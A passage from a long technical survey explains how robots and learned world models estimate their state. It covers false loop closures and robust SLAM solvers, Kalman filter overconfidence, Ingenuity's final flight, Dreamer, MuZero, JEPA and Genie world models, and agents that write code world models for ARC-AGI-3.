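A robot that kept both possibilities open at the entrance would have recovered, because seeing the water tower is over 100,000 times more probable if the robot is still at 6 than if the three false matches were correct. But twenty ambiguous matches with two options each give about a million combinations, so the system has to discard most of them and may discard the right one before the decisive reading arrives.

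Some systems merge hypotheses. *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation* (2026) describes a system that carries several weighted trajectories. When it accepts a loop closure between two of them, it optimises them together, adds their weights and deletes one. Merging limits the number of trajectories, but if the loop closure is false, the system has lost the alternative it would need to recover.

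Probabilistic data association averages over the possible matches. *Moment-Matching Probabilistic Data Association for Optimization-Based SLAM* (Nguyen, Turton and Meyer, 2026) argues that committing to one match makes a system overconfident, because the reported uncertainty leaves out the chance that the match is wrong. Its method weights each possible match by its probability and replaces the resulting mixture with a single bell curve that has the same mean and covariance. If the robot at the entrance considered both corridors equally likely, the mean would be 3.3 and the variance 12.2. The large variance correctly reflects the uncertainty about which corridor the robot is in, but the mean, which serves as the best estimate, puts the robot inside the wall between them.

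Nguyen and colleagues then turn the averaged result into an artificial measurement that a least-squares solver can use. This conversion works only if the reading has not increased the uncertainty, so it would fail in the corridor example, where the variance rises from 9 to 12.2. In preliminary numerical tests with missed landmarks and spurious readings, the method improved localisation over a standard solver that commits to one match.

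### Solvers that can reject a loop closure

Ordinary least squares squares every error, so one grossly wrong loop closure can outweigh hundreds of good measurements. Robust solvers limit that influence. The cleanest version caps the cost of each loop closure,

$$f_c(r) = \min(r^2, c^2),$$

where $r$ is the error divided by its standard deviation. Lajoie and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each closure a switch. The solver either keeps the closure and pays $r^2$, or rejects it and pays the fixed price $c^2$.

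If the corridors are 12 metres apart instead of 6 and $c^2$ is 3.84, keeping one false match adds a penalty of 14.4, mostly because the odometry no longer fits the map. Rejecting the match adds only 3.84, so the solver rejects it. But if the robot has falsely matched the entrance and four doors, rejecting all five matches adds 19.2, while keeping them adds only 15.7, because they agree with one another and the odometry has to be wrong only once. The map with the lowest total penalty then puts the robot in the wrong corridor.

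The solver might not find that map. If it starts from the odometry and improves its estimate in small steps, it stays at 12, because no small step lowers the cost. That is correct here, but it would also stay at 12 if the robot really were back in corridor A and its odometry had drifted by 12 metres. *Advances in Inference and Representation for Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) explains that loss functions that resist outliers also tend to create more of these poor local minima. Graduated non-convexity is meant to avoid them by starting with a smoother cost function and gradually making it more robust.

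Another approach, pairwise consistency maximisation, compares loop closures with one another before any optimisation. As *DARE-SLAM* (2021) explains, the movements around a closed loop should add up to zero. The method looks for the largest set of closures in which every pair passes this test. In the corridor example, suppose that the first door is 3 metres from the entrance. The robot drives 3 metres from the entrance of B to that door, which one false match links to the first door in A. The stored map then leads 3 metres back to the entrance of A, which the other false match links to the entrance of B, where the robot started. The movements add up to zero, so the two false matches pass the test.

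*Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) describes pairwise consistency and graduated non-convexity as very effective against perceptual aliasing, though not against a robot on the team that deliberately reports misleading data. But *SLAM with Objects using a Nonparametric Pose Graph* (2017) points out that robust methods assume correct matches outnumber false ones. That assumption often fails in a building with many copies of the same object.

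Lajoie and colleagues tried to model the agreement between false loop closures directly. Their solver adds a penalty for keeping one loop closure while rejecting its neighbour, so it tends to accept or reject whole groups. In a simulation on a 20-by-10 grid of positions, it rejected every false closure even when half of all closures were false. But the researchers had made each simulated group entirely true or entirely false, which suits the penalty.

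They also planted 20 false closures in each of three real recordings. On one, called CSAIL, their solver cut the average position error to 3% of the odometry's. A competing method, Dynamic Covariance Scaling, did almost as well with one setting of its main parameter, but was no better than odometry with the recommended setting. An engineer choosing the parameter for a new building would need an independent way to tell which result was right.

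### When a filter is too sure of itself

Even when every match is correct, the extended Kalman filter can underestimate its uncertainty because it computes its linear approximations around different estimates over time.

Suppose a robot with an uncertain heading maps a landmark 10 metres ahead. Each degree of heading error displaces the landmark by 17.5 cm to one side, and the filter stores this link in its covariance matrix. If the robot stands still and measures the landmark again, the heading error and the displacement cancel, so the new reading contains no information about the heading. But if the filter now estimates the distance as 9 metres, it recalculates the effect of each degree as only 15.7 cm. The two figures no longer cancel, and the filter treats the difference of about 2 cm as a real effect of the heading on the reading. It then reduces the heading's variance, even though the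 reading still contains no information about which way the robot faces.

Each reduction is small, but they add up over thousands of readings. When the filter's variance is too small, its gate also rejects correct readings. A least-squares solver avoids the problem by recomputing all its tangents at the latest estimate, so it uses 9 metres in both places.

Engineers detect this overconfidence with the normalised estimation error squared:

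$$\epsilon_t = (x_t - \hat x_t)^\top P_t^{-1} (x_t - \hat x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the true state, $\hat x_t$ the estimate and $P_t$ the covariance matrix the filter reports. If the reported covariance is correct, $\epsilon_t$ averages 1 for a position on a line and 3 for a pose on a flat floor. A single run is weak evidence, so engineers average $\epsilon_t$ over many. For one quantity and 50 independent runs, the average should fall between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of tests. A higher value means the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means it is too cautious.

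The filter that discarded the covariance between robot and landmark would clearly fail. After ten readings, its reported variance was 0.13, while the best possible estimate had a variance of 0.86, so its squared error divided by its reported variance would average at least 6.6.

The formula resembles the gate's, but the gate compares a reading with a prediction, while this test compares the estimate with the truth. In the first corridor example, the gate's squared normalised error at the last door was 0.07. The robot's estimate there was 0.21 with a variance of 0.32, but its true position was 6, so $\epsilon_t$ was 104. The robot could not have computed $\epsilon_t$ itself, because it did not know its true position. Neural world models also need their stated errors compared with their actual errors.

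### An error that no internal check can reveal

A false match leaves traces, such as odometry that fits badly, but some errors leave none. Suppose a robot's designers overestimated its wheel radius by 5%. The robot calculates distance from the number of wheel turns, so it maps a 20-metre corridor as 21 metres. Its single camera cannot determine scale, so the software takes the scale from the wheels, and the camera's map is also 5% too large.

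An operator now tells the robot to stop 10 metres along the corridor. The robot stops when its wheel measurement reaches 10 metres, but it is actually $10/1.05 = 9.52$ metres along. It reports no error.

Every reading agrees with the map, so the gate detects no discrepancy and a robust solver rejects nothing. All the hypotheses contain the same wrong wheel radius. When the robot drives back, the loop closes perfectly because the wheels register 21 metres in each direction, although the robot travels only 20. The error is shared because the wrong radius affects both where the robot stops and its measurement of where it stopped.

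The robot can still find its way around. A door at 10 metres appears on its map at 10.5, and the wheels also measure 10.5 when the robot reaches it. The error matters when the robot uses a measurement from another source, such as an architect's plan, an instruction in metres or another robot's map.

The designers could have the solver estimate the wheel radius as one more unknown. That works only if the robot also has a measurement whose scale doesn't depend on the wheel radius, such as a lidar range. Without one, a larger radius and a larger building fit the data just as well as the true ones.

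### Scoring against an outside measurement

Researchers therefore score SLAM systems against ground truth from equipment that the system does not use, such as motion-capture cameras, surveyed markers or a more accurate sensor. A common score is the absolute trajectory error,

$$\text{ATE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - S(\hat p_i) \rVert^2},$$

where $p_i$ is a true position, $\hat p_i$ the estimate and $S$ an alignment that brings the two paths into the same coordinates. An alignment that rescales the path can hide an error of scale, as with the room estimated at twice its real size. If somebody measures the robot with the wrong wheel radius at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, the score depends on what the alignment may change.

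| The alignment may | Absolute trajectory error |
|---|---|
| change nothing | 0.61 m |
| shift the path | 0.35 m |
| shift and rescale the path | 0.00 m |

Relative error, which compares the movement between pairs of positions, shows that each 5-metre leg is 5% too long. But if the researchers rescale the path first, relative error doesn't show this either.

The reference has its own errors, which should at least have a different cause from the system's. *P-POSEMEM* (2026), which studies how a robot's memory of objects should change when its map is corrected, used lidar to check a robot that navigated by stereo camera. On a 99.18-metre indoor loop, the lidar path ended within about 10 cm (0.10% of the loop's length) of where it should have, while the camera's path missed by about 20 metres (20.07%). Closing a loop does not test scale, as the wheel example shows, but lidar measures distance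 with light, so an error in the camera would not affect it. The researchers describe this reference as relative, suitable for judging map corrections but not absolute position. They also used it to check every loop closure, which keeps false closures out of the test.

For their real recordings, Lajoie and colleagues used a weaker reference, the trajectory that optimisation gave before they added the false closures. Comparing each result with this trajectory measures how well a solver undid the added errors. A mistake already in the original data, such as a wrong scale, would appear in both trajectories and so would not affect the score.

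### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, the first aircraft to fly on another planet, had no outside reference during flight. Signals take at least five minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so it had to navigate alone. According to NASA, it estimated its position, velocity and orientation by integrating inertial sensor readings over time. Small errors grow during integration, so the helicopter also tracked ground features with a downward-looking camera. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) identifies the navigation algorithm as an extended Kalman filter.

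The engineers had designed Ingenuity's camera system for flat ground covered in pebbles. On its 70th flight, in December 2023, the helicopter crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had yet flown over, according to *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the project for NASA. On the next flight, navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing. SpaceNews reported from the investigators' briefing that the helicopter was moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second when it landed, five times what its designers had allowed for, but had no apparent damage.

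Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was meant as a short vertical hop. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Images later showed severe damage to its rotor blades.

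Twelve seconds is long enough for inertial errors to matter. For example, an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared would add 0.6 metres per second of sideways speed in that time, more than the design limit of about 0.5. An altimeter corrects the height but not this sideways drift. Unlike the robot with the wrong wheel radius, a helicopter can detect its problem by counting the features it is tracking, but it still has to rely on the velocity estimate to land.

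The investigators inferred the sideways speed at touchdown from photographs showing that the helicopter had bounced and ploughed through the sand at the landing site. In the scenario they consider most likely, Ingenuity hit the slope of a sand ripple, pitched and rolled, and the sudden movement overloaded the blades, snapping all four about a third of the way from the tip. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said other scenarios also fit the limited data. Fatigue or hidden damage from the previous landing could have weakened the blades, and they may have broken just before touchdown rather than after.

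## How a neural world model is learned from experience

Ingenuity's engineers decided before launch that its filter would estimate position, velocity and orientation. The mapping robots' designers likewise chose the landmarks and coordinates, and wrote equations for how the wheels move the robot and what its sensors should then measure. But an agent that learns a video game from the screen receives only thousands of pixel values per frame and a record of its own button presses. Nobody tells it that the picture shows a maze. In POMDP terms, it starts without the transition function $T$, the observation function $O$ or even the set of states $S$.

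A neural world model has a latent state, a list of numbers that a network computes from past observations and actions and uses to predict what comes next. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls this state "belief-like" because, like a belief, it has to summarise the history. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded experience, so the latent state tends to contain whatever information helps with those predictions.

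Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in a latent state, so they are even more arbitrary than coordinates in SLAM. A mapping robot could shift and rotate its whole map without changing how well it fits the readings. In a neural world model, any one-to-one recoding of the latent states predicts equally well if the rest of the network changes to match, so two networks can learn the same maze without any number in one meaning the same thing as a number in the other.

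### The recurrent state-space model

The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) is the world model inside Dreamer, a series of reinforcement-learning agents. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state has two parts. The memory $d_t$ is a fixed-length list of numbers that a recurrent network updates at every step. (The Dreamer papers call it $h_t$, which here already stands for the full history.) The other part, $z_t$, describes the current moment with a set of discrete variables, like a row of many-sided dice. Each step has four stages:

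$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:} \quad & d_t = f(d_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{prior:} \quad & \hat z_t \sim p(z_t \mid d_t) \\
\text{posterior:} \quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid d_t, o_t) \\
\text{outputs:} \quad & \hat o_t,\ \hat r_t,\ \hat c_t \sim p(\cdot \mid d_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a robot drives through a doorway. The recurrent network combines the old memory, the old $z$ and the drive command into a new memory, $d_t$. Before the camera image arrives, a second network computes the prior from that memory alone. It might give 70% to the code the model has learned to use for corridors and 30% to the code for offices. When the image arrives, an encoder network takes the image and the memory and outputs the posterior, perhaps 99% for the corridor code. The model draws $z_t$ from the posterior and carries it into the next step. The remaining networks use $d_t$ and $z_t$ to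 reconstruct the image and predict the reward ($\hat r_t$) and whether the episode continues ($\hat c_t$).

These stages line up with the two steps of the Bayes filter.

| | Bayes filter | RSSM |
|---|---|---|
| Carried from step to step | A probability for every state | The memory $d_t$ and one sampled $z_t$ |
| Before the observation | Apply $T$ to the old belief | Update the memory and compute the prior |
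| After the observation | Multiply by $O$ and rescale | Compute the posterior with the encoder |
| Where the functions come from | A designer | Training on recorded experience |

The RSSM's correction step only loosely matches that of a Bayes filter. A Bayes filter multiplies its prediction by the likelihood of the observation, so a state it has ruled out stays ruled out. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the RSSM's encoder is a separate network whose output replaces the prediction. Training can teach the encoder to give the memory its proper weight against the image, but the design doesn't guarantee it. The paper proposes a version in which the observation adds evidence to the prediction instead of replacing it.

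The RSSM also continues from a single sample. If the robot in the five-cell ring could be in either cell 3 or cell 5, an RSSM would sample one of them and continue from it, although its memory might retain some of the uncertainty. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, let Dreamer explore several latent states in parallel, much as a particle filter keeps several guesses. The change raised the score by 4.5% and cut the variance between episodes by 28%, but only in one small game of tag.

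### The loss that pulls prior and posterior together

To learn how its environment behaves, the model has to make the prior resemble the posterior, which has the advantage of the image. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

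Training should not close this gap completely, as the ring example shows. The divergence between the robot's beliefs just before and just after the second "door" reading is 0.46 nats. For a "no door" reading it would have been 0.27, and the average, weighted by how likely each reading was, is 0.35. Training could not improve this robot's predictions, because its map and sensor model were already correct. The 0.35 nats measure how much the robot learns on average from the second reading, and an encoder could reduce that figure to zero only by ignoring the sensor.

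A network can therefore lower the divergence in a good way, by predicting better, or in a bad way, by discarding whatever it can't predict. DreamerV3 splits the divergence into two terms so that it can weight these differently:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L &= \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\, \mathcal L_{\text{rep}}, \\
\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p]\big), \\
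\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)]\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", marks the distribution that a term does not update. $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict. $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent state easier to predict, and has a tenth of the weight of $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$. Neither term has any effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat, so the 0.35 nats in the ring would not push the encoder to ignore the door sensor. $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation signal. If the encoder discarded the image, the model could not reconstruct it and this loss would be high.

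Some pressure towards predictability is useful because, as Hafner and colleagues explain, complex 3D scenes contain details an agent doesn't need. They add that in some games with static backgrounds a few pixels can decide the outcome, so earlier models needed a different weight on $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ for each kind of environment. With the small weight and the 1-nat floor, the same settings worked for more than 150 tasks, on which DreamerV3 outperformed a wide range of specialised methods.

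Later models keep this scheme but change the memory. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with TWISTER and R2I. TWISTER replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, and R2I uses a structured state-space model, a type of network designed for long sequences.

### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

Dreamer trains its policy inside its world model, so the policy needs less practice in the real environment. This training uses two more networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of a latent state. That value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, with later rewards counting slightly less.

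Practice starts from latent states that the encoder computed from real recordings. At each step, the actor picks an action, the recurrent network updates the memory, and the model draws the next $z$ from the prior, since there is no new image from which to compute a posterior. The reward network then supplies a reward, and the cycle repeats until the rollout is 16 steps long. These are the prediction steps of a Bayes filter without any corrections, so errors can accumulate.

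The critic and the actor then learn from the $\lambda$-return, which Wen and colleagues write as

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big], \qquad R_H = v(s_H).$$

Here $s_t$ is the latent state ($d_t$ and $z_t$ together), $v$ is the critic's estimate, $\gamma$ is the discount and $H$ is the last step of the rollout. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance in the return between the imagined future and the critic's estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, uses $\lambda = 0.95$.

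For example, a two-step rollout might have no discount, rewards of 0 and then 1, and a critic that values every state at 0.5. The return at the end is 0.5. One step earlier it is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, and at the start it is $0 + 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 1.5 = 1.45$. This is higher than the critic's estimate of 0.5, so training raises that estimate and makes the actor more likely to choose the first action.

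Because the rollout is short, the agent depends heavily on the critic. DreamerV3 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 16 steps away still counts for 95% of one received now. If rewards came at a steady rate, about 95% of the total return would come after the end of the rollout, where only the critic estimates it.

In DreamerV3, all of this runs while the agent acts in the real environment. The new recordings are added to the training data, so the model improves in the situations the agent now encounters. The agent chooses its actions by sampling from the actor, without planning.

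*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the real environment during training. One network compresses each video frame into a list of numbers, and a transformer predicts the next frame's list from the last 192 frames and the actions between them. Because the model has no RSSM, there is no prior and posterior for a loss to pull together. A real frame corrects the model by entering the 192-frame window in place of a predicted one.

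Dreamer 4 first learned to predict video, then to imitate the human players and predict the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, the researchers froze the transformer and improved the policy on imagined rollouts, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour. They tested the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent that imitated the same recordings starting from Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes. According to the paper, no earlier agent had obtained diamonds from recordings alone.

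The agent found only seven diamonds, and the researchers prompted it through the intermediate tasks in a fixed order. The pickaxe figure and the finding that practice in imagination helped more at the harder milestones are better evidence. Because the agent was tested in the actual game, its score cannot come from a policy that merely exploited errors in its model.

### What the model has to predict

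The training loss determines what information a latent state keeps. Zhu compares a world model to a weather model, which captures only the properties of the atmosphere that a forecast needs. Researchers have settled on four main training targets, and each leads the latent state to leave out different information.

| Training target | Example | Errors that training penalises | What the model can leave out |
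|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Dreamer | Wrong pixels and rewards | Details too small to affect the loss much |
| Reward and value | MuZero | Wrong rewards, values and choices of action | Anything that doesn't affect the task |
| Learned features | V-JEPA 2 | Wrong features of future images | Anything the encoder ignores |
| Video | Genie | Frames that don't look right | Whatever the coming frames don't need |

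The results for these families are hard to compare. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic World Modeling* that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves task performance.

**Observations.** Reconstruction lets the model learn from every frame, even when the agent has never earned a reward. Hafner and colleagues tested its importance in DreamerV3 by letting either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors shape the latent state, but not both. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. However, the loss adds up error over pixels, so large objects affect it more than small ones, even when the small ones matter more to the task. Errors in a patterned carpet that fills half the image add a lot to the loss, while missing the small red light that shows whether a charger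 works adds almost nothing. Wen and colleagues list R2-Dreamer, from 2026, as a recurrent model that learns its latent states without reconstruction.

MuZero, which DeepMind developed for board games and Atari games, learns to predict rewards and values without reconstructing images. Its encoder turns recent observations into a latent state. For each candidate action, its dynamics network predicts the next latent state and the reward. Another network outputs a value and a probability for each possible next action. A tree search uses these predictions to look several moves ahead. Training brings the predicted rewards closer to the rewards that followed, the values closer to the later returns, and the action probabilities closer to the moves that the search favored.

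The theory behind this is value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it for a chosen set of policies $\pi$ and value functions $V$. If the rewards agree, a learned transition function $\hat T$ is equivalent to the true $T$ when

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

for every state and every $\pi$ and $V$ in the set. Suppose an action really leads, with equal chances, to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A model that always predicts a third state worth 5 satisfies the equation, since the average is 5 either way, though it is wrong about what will happen every single time. If a new task makes the two real outcomes worth 8 and 10 and leaves the third state at 5, the true average is 9 and the model still gives 5.

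A small model can therefore plan well for one task and be useless as a description of the environment. Zidan and colleagues report that MuZero reached superhuman play in several games without being given their rules. But DreamerV3 later outperformed it across 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computing power, which suggests that predicting only what matters for a task doesn't necessarily let a model learn the task with less computing power.

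**Learned features.** A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the features an encoder will output for a future image, without predicting the image itself. If the encoder ignores details such as how leaves flutter, the model doesn't have to predict them. But if the encoder gave every image the same features, the predictions would be perfectly accurate and useless. One way to avoid this is to train the encoder first and then freeze it.

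*RoboJEPA* (2026) does so with the encoder of V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues trained in 2025 on more than a million hours of internet video. A second network learns from robot demonstrations how actions change the features. For each task, the robot receives a photograph of the goal. It samples many action sequences, predicts the features each would produce, keeps the sequences whose predicted features are closest to those of the photograph, and samples again around those sequences. Then it executes the first action of the best plan and plans again.

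Predicting features is much faster than predicting pixels. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), Assran and colleagues' robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, while planning with generated pixels takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions. This comparison covers only speed, not which plans work better. The survey also notes a drawback of predicting features, which is that the model produces no picture a person could inspect.

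*VJEPA* (2026) also objects that existing JEPA world models are deterministic. If a ball could roll left or right, such a model still outputs one set of features. With a squared-error loss, this would be the average of the two outcomes, much like the position estimate that put a robot inside the wall between two corridors. *VJEPA* instead predicts a probability distribution, which would let an agent update a belief as a Bayes filter does. *From Generation to Simulation* notes that the evidence for VJEPA so far consists of theory and toy experiments.

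**Video.** Google DeepMind's Genie systems generate an environment from a description and draw it frame by frame as the user moves through it. These frames are Genie's product, whereas Dreamer's decoder mainly serves to shape the latent state. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the latest version in October 2026, and Google opened it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November. Press reports give it a figure of two minutes of consistency, which refers to its memory of a scene.

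Dreamer 4 belongs partly to this family, since people can play inside its generated video, and it provides the clearest measurement of what data such a model needs. Most video on the internet has no record of actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but included the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. The model gained 85% of the improvement that a full set of action labels would have brought on one measure of image similarity, and all of it on another. When they withheld every action from two regions of the game that look nothing like the rest, the model still gained 76% and 80% on these measures. It had evidently learned what the controls do in general and could apply that to places it had seen only in video without actions.

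### Does such a model contain a map?

None of these losses explicitly trains the network to represent a map or a pose. A network might still learn to represent them because they help with prediction, or it might predict well enough with a less complete representation.

Researchers have looked for maps with probes, which are small networks trained to read a particular quantity, such as the layout of the walls, from an agent's internal numbers. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that could sense only their own movement and were rewarded for reaching a target point in simulated buildings. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time in buildings they had never visited. A probe could recover a partial floor plan from their memory, with detours that had led nowhere largely missing. A successful probe shows that the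 information is present, but not that the policy uses it. However, these agents did take shortcuts, which is hard to do without some kind of map.

A person can test a generated world without a probe by turning the camera away from an object, turning back and checking whether the object is still there. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap included this test among 16 tasks that a player attempted inside several Minecraft world models. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, 5 in the larger version of Oasis and none in Lucid-v1. Building failed in Oasis because, after the player had placed a few blocks, the model generated whole structures that nobody had built. It had learned what usually follows a few blocks, and this overrode the record of what the player had done.

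Dreamer 4 also has a short memory of 192 frames, which cover 9.6 seconds of play. If the player looks at a door, turns away for twelve seconds and turns back, no frame showing the door remains in memory, so the model can only generate a plausible view. A mapping robot that closes a loop by returning to the door can correct its map against the real door. Dreamer 4 has no real door to check against, and it generates later frames based on whatever it drew.

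The Genie systems have extended this span. Genie 2, from late 2024, retained what was out of view for about 10 seconds, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, claimed a visual memory of up to a minute and showed trees beside a building that stayed the same as they went in and out of view. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. The doubling makes sense only if it refers to memory, because the Genie 3 announcement already described worlds that stay largely consistent for several minutes. These are a company's figures for its own product, and details can still drift in longer simulations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds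 With Built-In Audio*. Genie 4 also uses Gemini models to help keep a scene coherent, so the two minutes may not measure the video model's memory alone.

An explicit spatial memory would remove the time limit. Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting reconstruct a scene from photographs and store it as a three-dimensional object, so a wall that leaves the view remains stored when the camera returns. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 does not use such a representation and that its consistency emerged from training. They argue that generating each frame anew makes its worlds far more dynamic. Their argument has some merit, because pedestrians, unlike walls, should not stay fixed in place.

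A compromise is to store each past frame with its camera pose and give the generator the frames that overlap the current view. This brings back the problems of SLAM, because the system has to estimate where the camera is. If that estimate has drifted, the system will retrieve frames from the wrong place, such as another corridor, and generate a continuation of those instead.

Turning the camera away and back tests only whether a scene matches the model's own earlier output. A generated office could pass this test every time and still have a wall where the real office has a door. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that Genie 3 cannot reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.

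## Agents that write their world model as a program

Dreamer 4 learned one game from thousands of hours of recorded play. An agent that has only a few dozen moves to learn a new game can't train a neural network that way. But a language model already contains a lot of general knowledge about games and objects. If a square moves one cell to the right after a key press, the model may immediately write that rule as a line of Python.

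These agents write their hypothesis about the environment as a program. One function takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and another draws a state as a picture. The agent can run the program to predict what an action would do. People can also read the program, which is hardly possible with a latent state.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) credits two earlier systems with establishing the approach. WorldCoder writes a Python model from its own interactions, revises the model when it contradicts a recorded transition, and plans with it. Code World Models generates and repairs such programs with a language model and a tree search. But *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) points out that WorldCoder needs somebody to supply a symbolic description of the scene. An agent that sees only coloured cells also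 has to work out which cells form an object.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a collection of small puzzle games that test this ability. Each frame is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until it acts. Nobody tells the agent what the keys do or what counts as winning. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

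The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the agent's number of actions with a person's. Ten people try each game. The baseline for a level, $h_l$, is the number of actions taken by the upper-median person among those who completed it, such as the third-best of five. If the agent takes $a_l$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

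An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The formula allows up to 132% for a level, although the maximum stated in the text is 115%.) The game's score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. In a game of five levels, an agent that matches the person's action count on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15 = 47\%$.

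Each key press an agent uses to test a hypothesis lowers its score, because only actions in the game are counted. Reasoning and running code are not counted, so the agent could simulate a million moves in its own program before each real one without lowering its score.

When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Scores have since risen sharply, but they depend on the harness, the software that passes frames to the model, sends its actions to the game and stores information between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives results for two harnesses on games that the foundation does not publish. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news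 report by Faisal (2026), gives newer figures from the foundation's December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

Memory probably explains much of the difference between the harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported 38.3% with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old context. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls the improvement a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the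 same games. In a clearer example from the same article, GPT-5.6 Sol with the two settings solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Strong models may also write something close to a program without being asked. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra represented game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning and tracking the game state.

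### From a recorded move to a plan

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a system from May 2026 that requires the agent to write its world model as a program. The system uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can edit files and run Python. A simple script starts the game and sends the agent standard prompts that contain no game-specific information.

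Suppose a level shows a blue square in column 7 and a grey cell in column 11 of the same row. The agent presses the right key three times, and the square moves to columns 8, 9 and 10. The system records every frame and action. The agent then writes a program in which the right key adds one to the square's column. On the fourth press, the square stays in column 10.

The agent now runs the replay check, which compares the program with the whole record. The program constructs a starting state from the first frame, then applies the recorded actions one after another:

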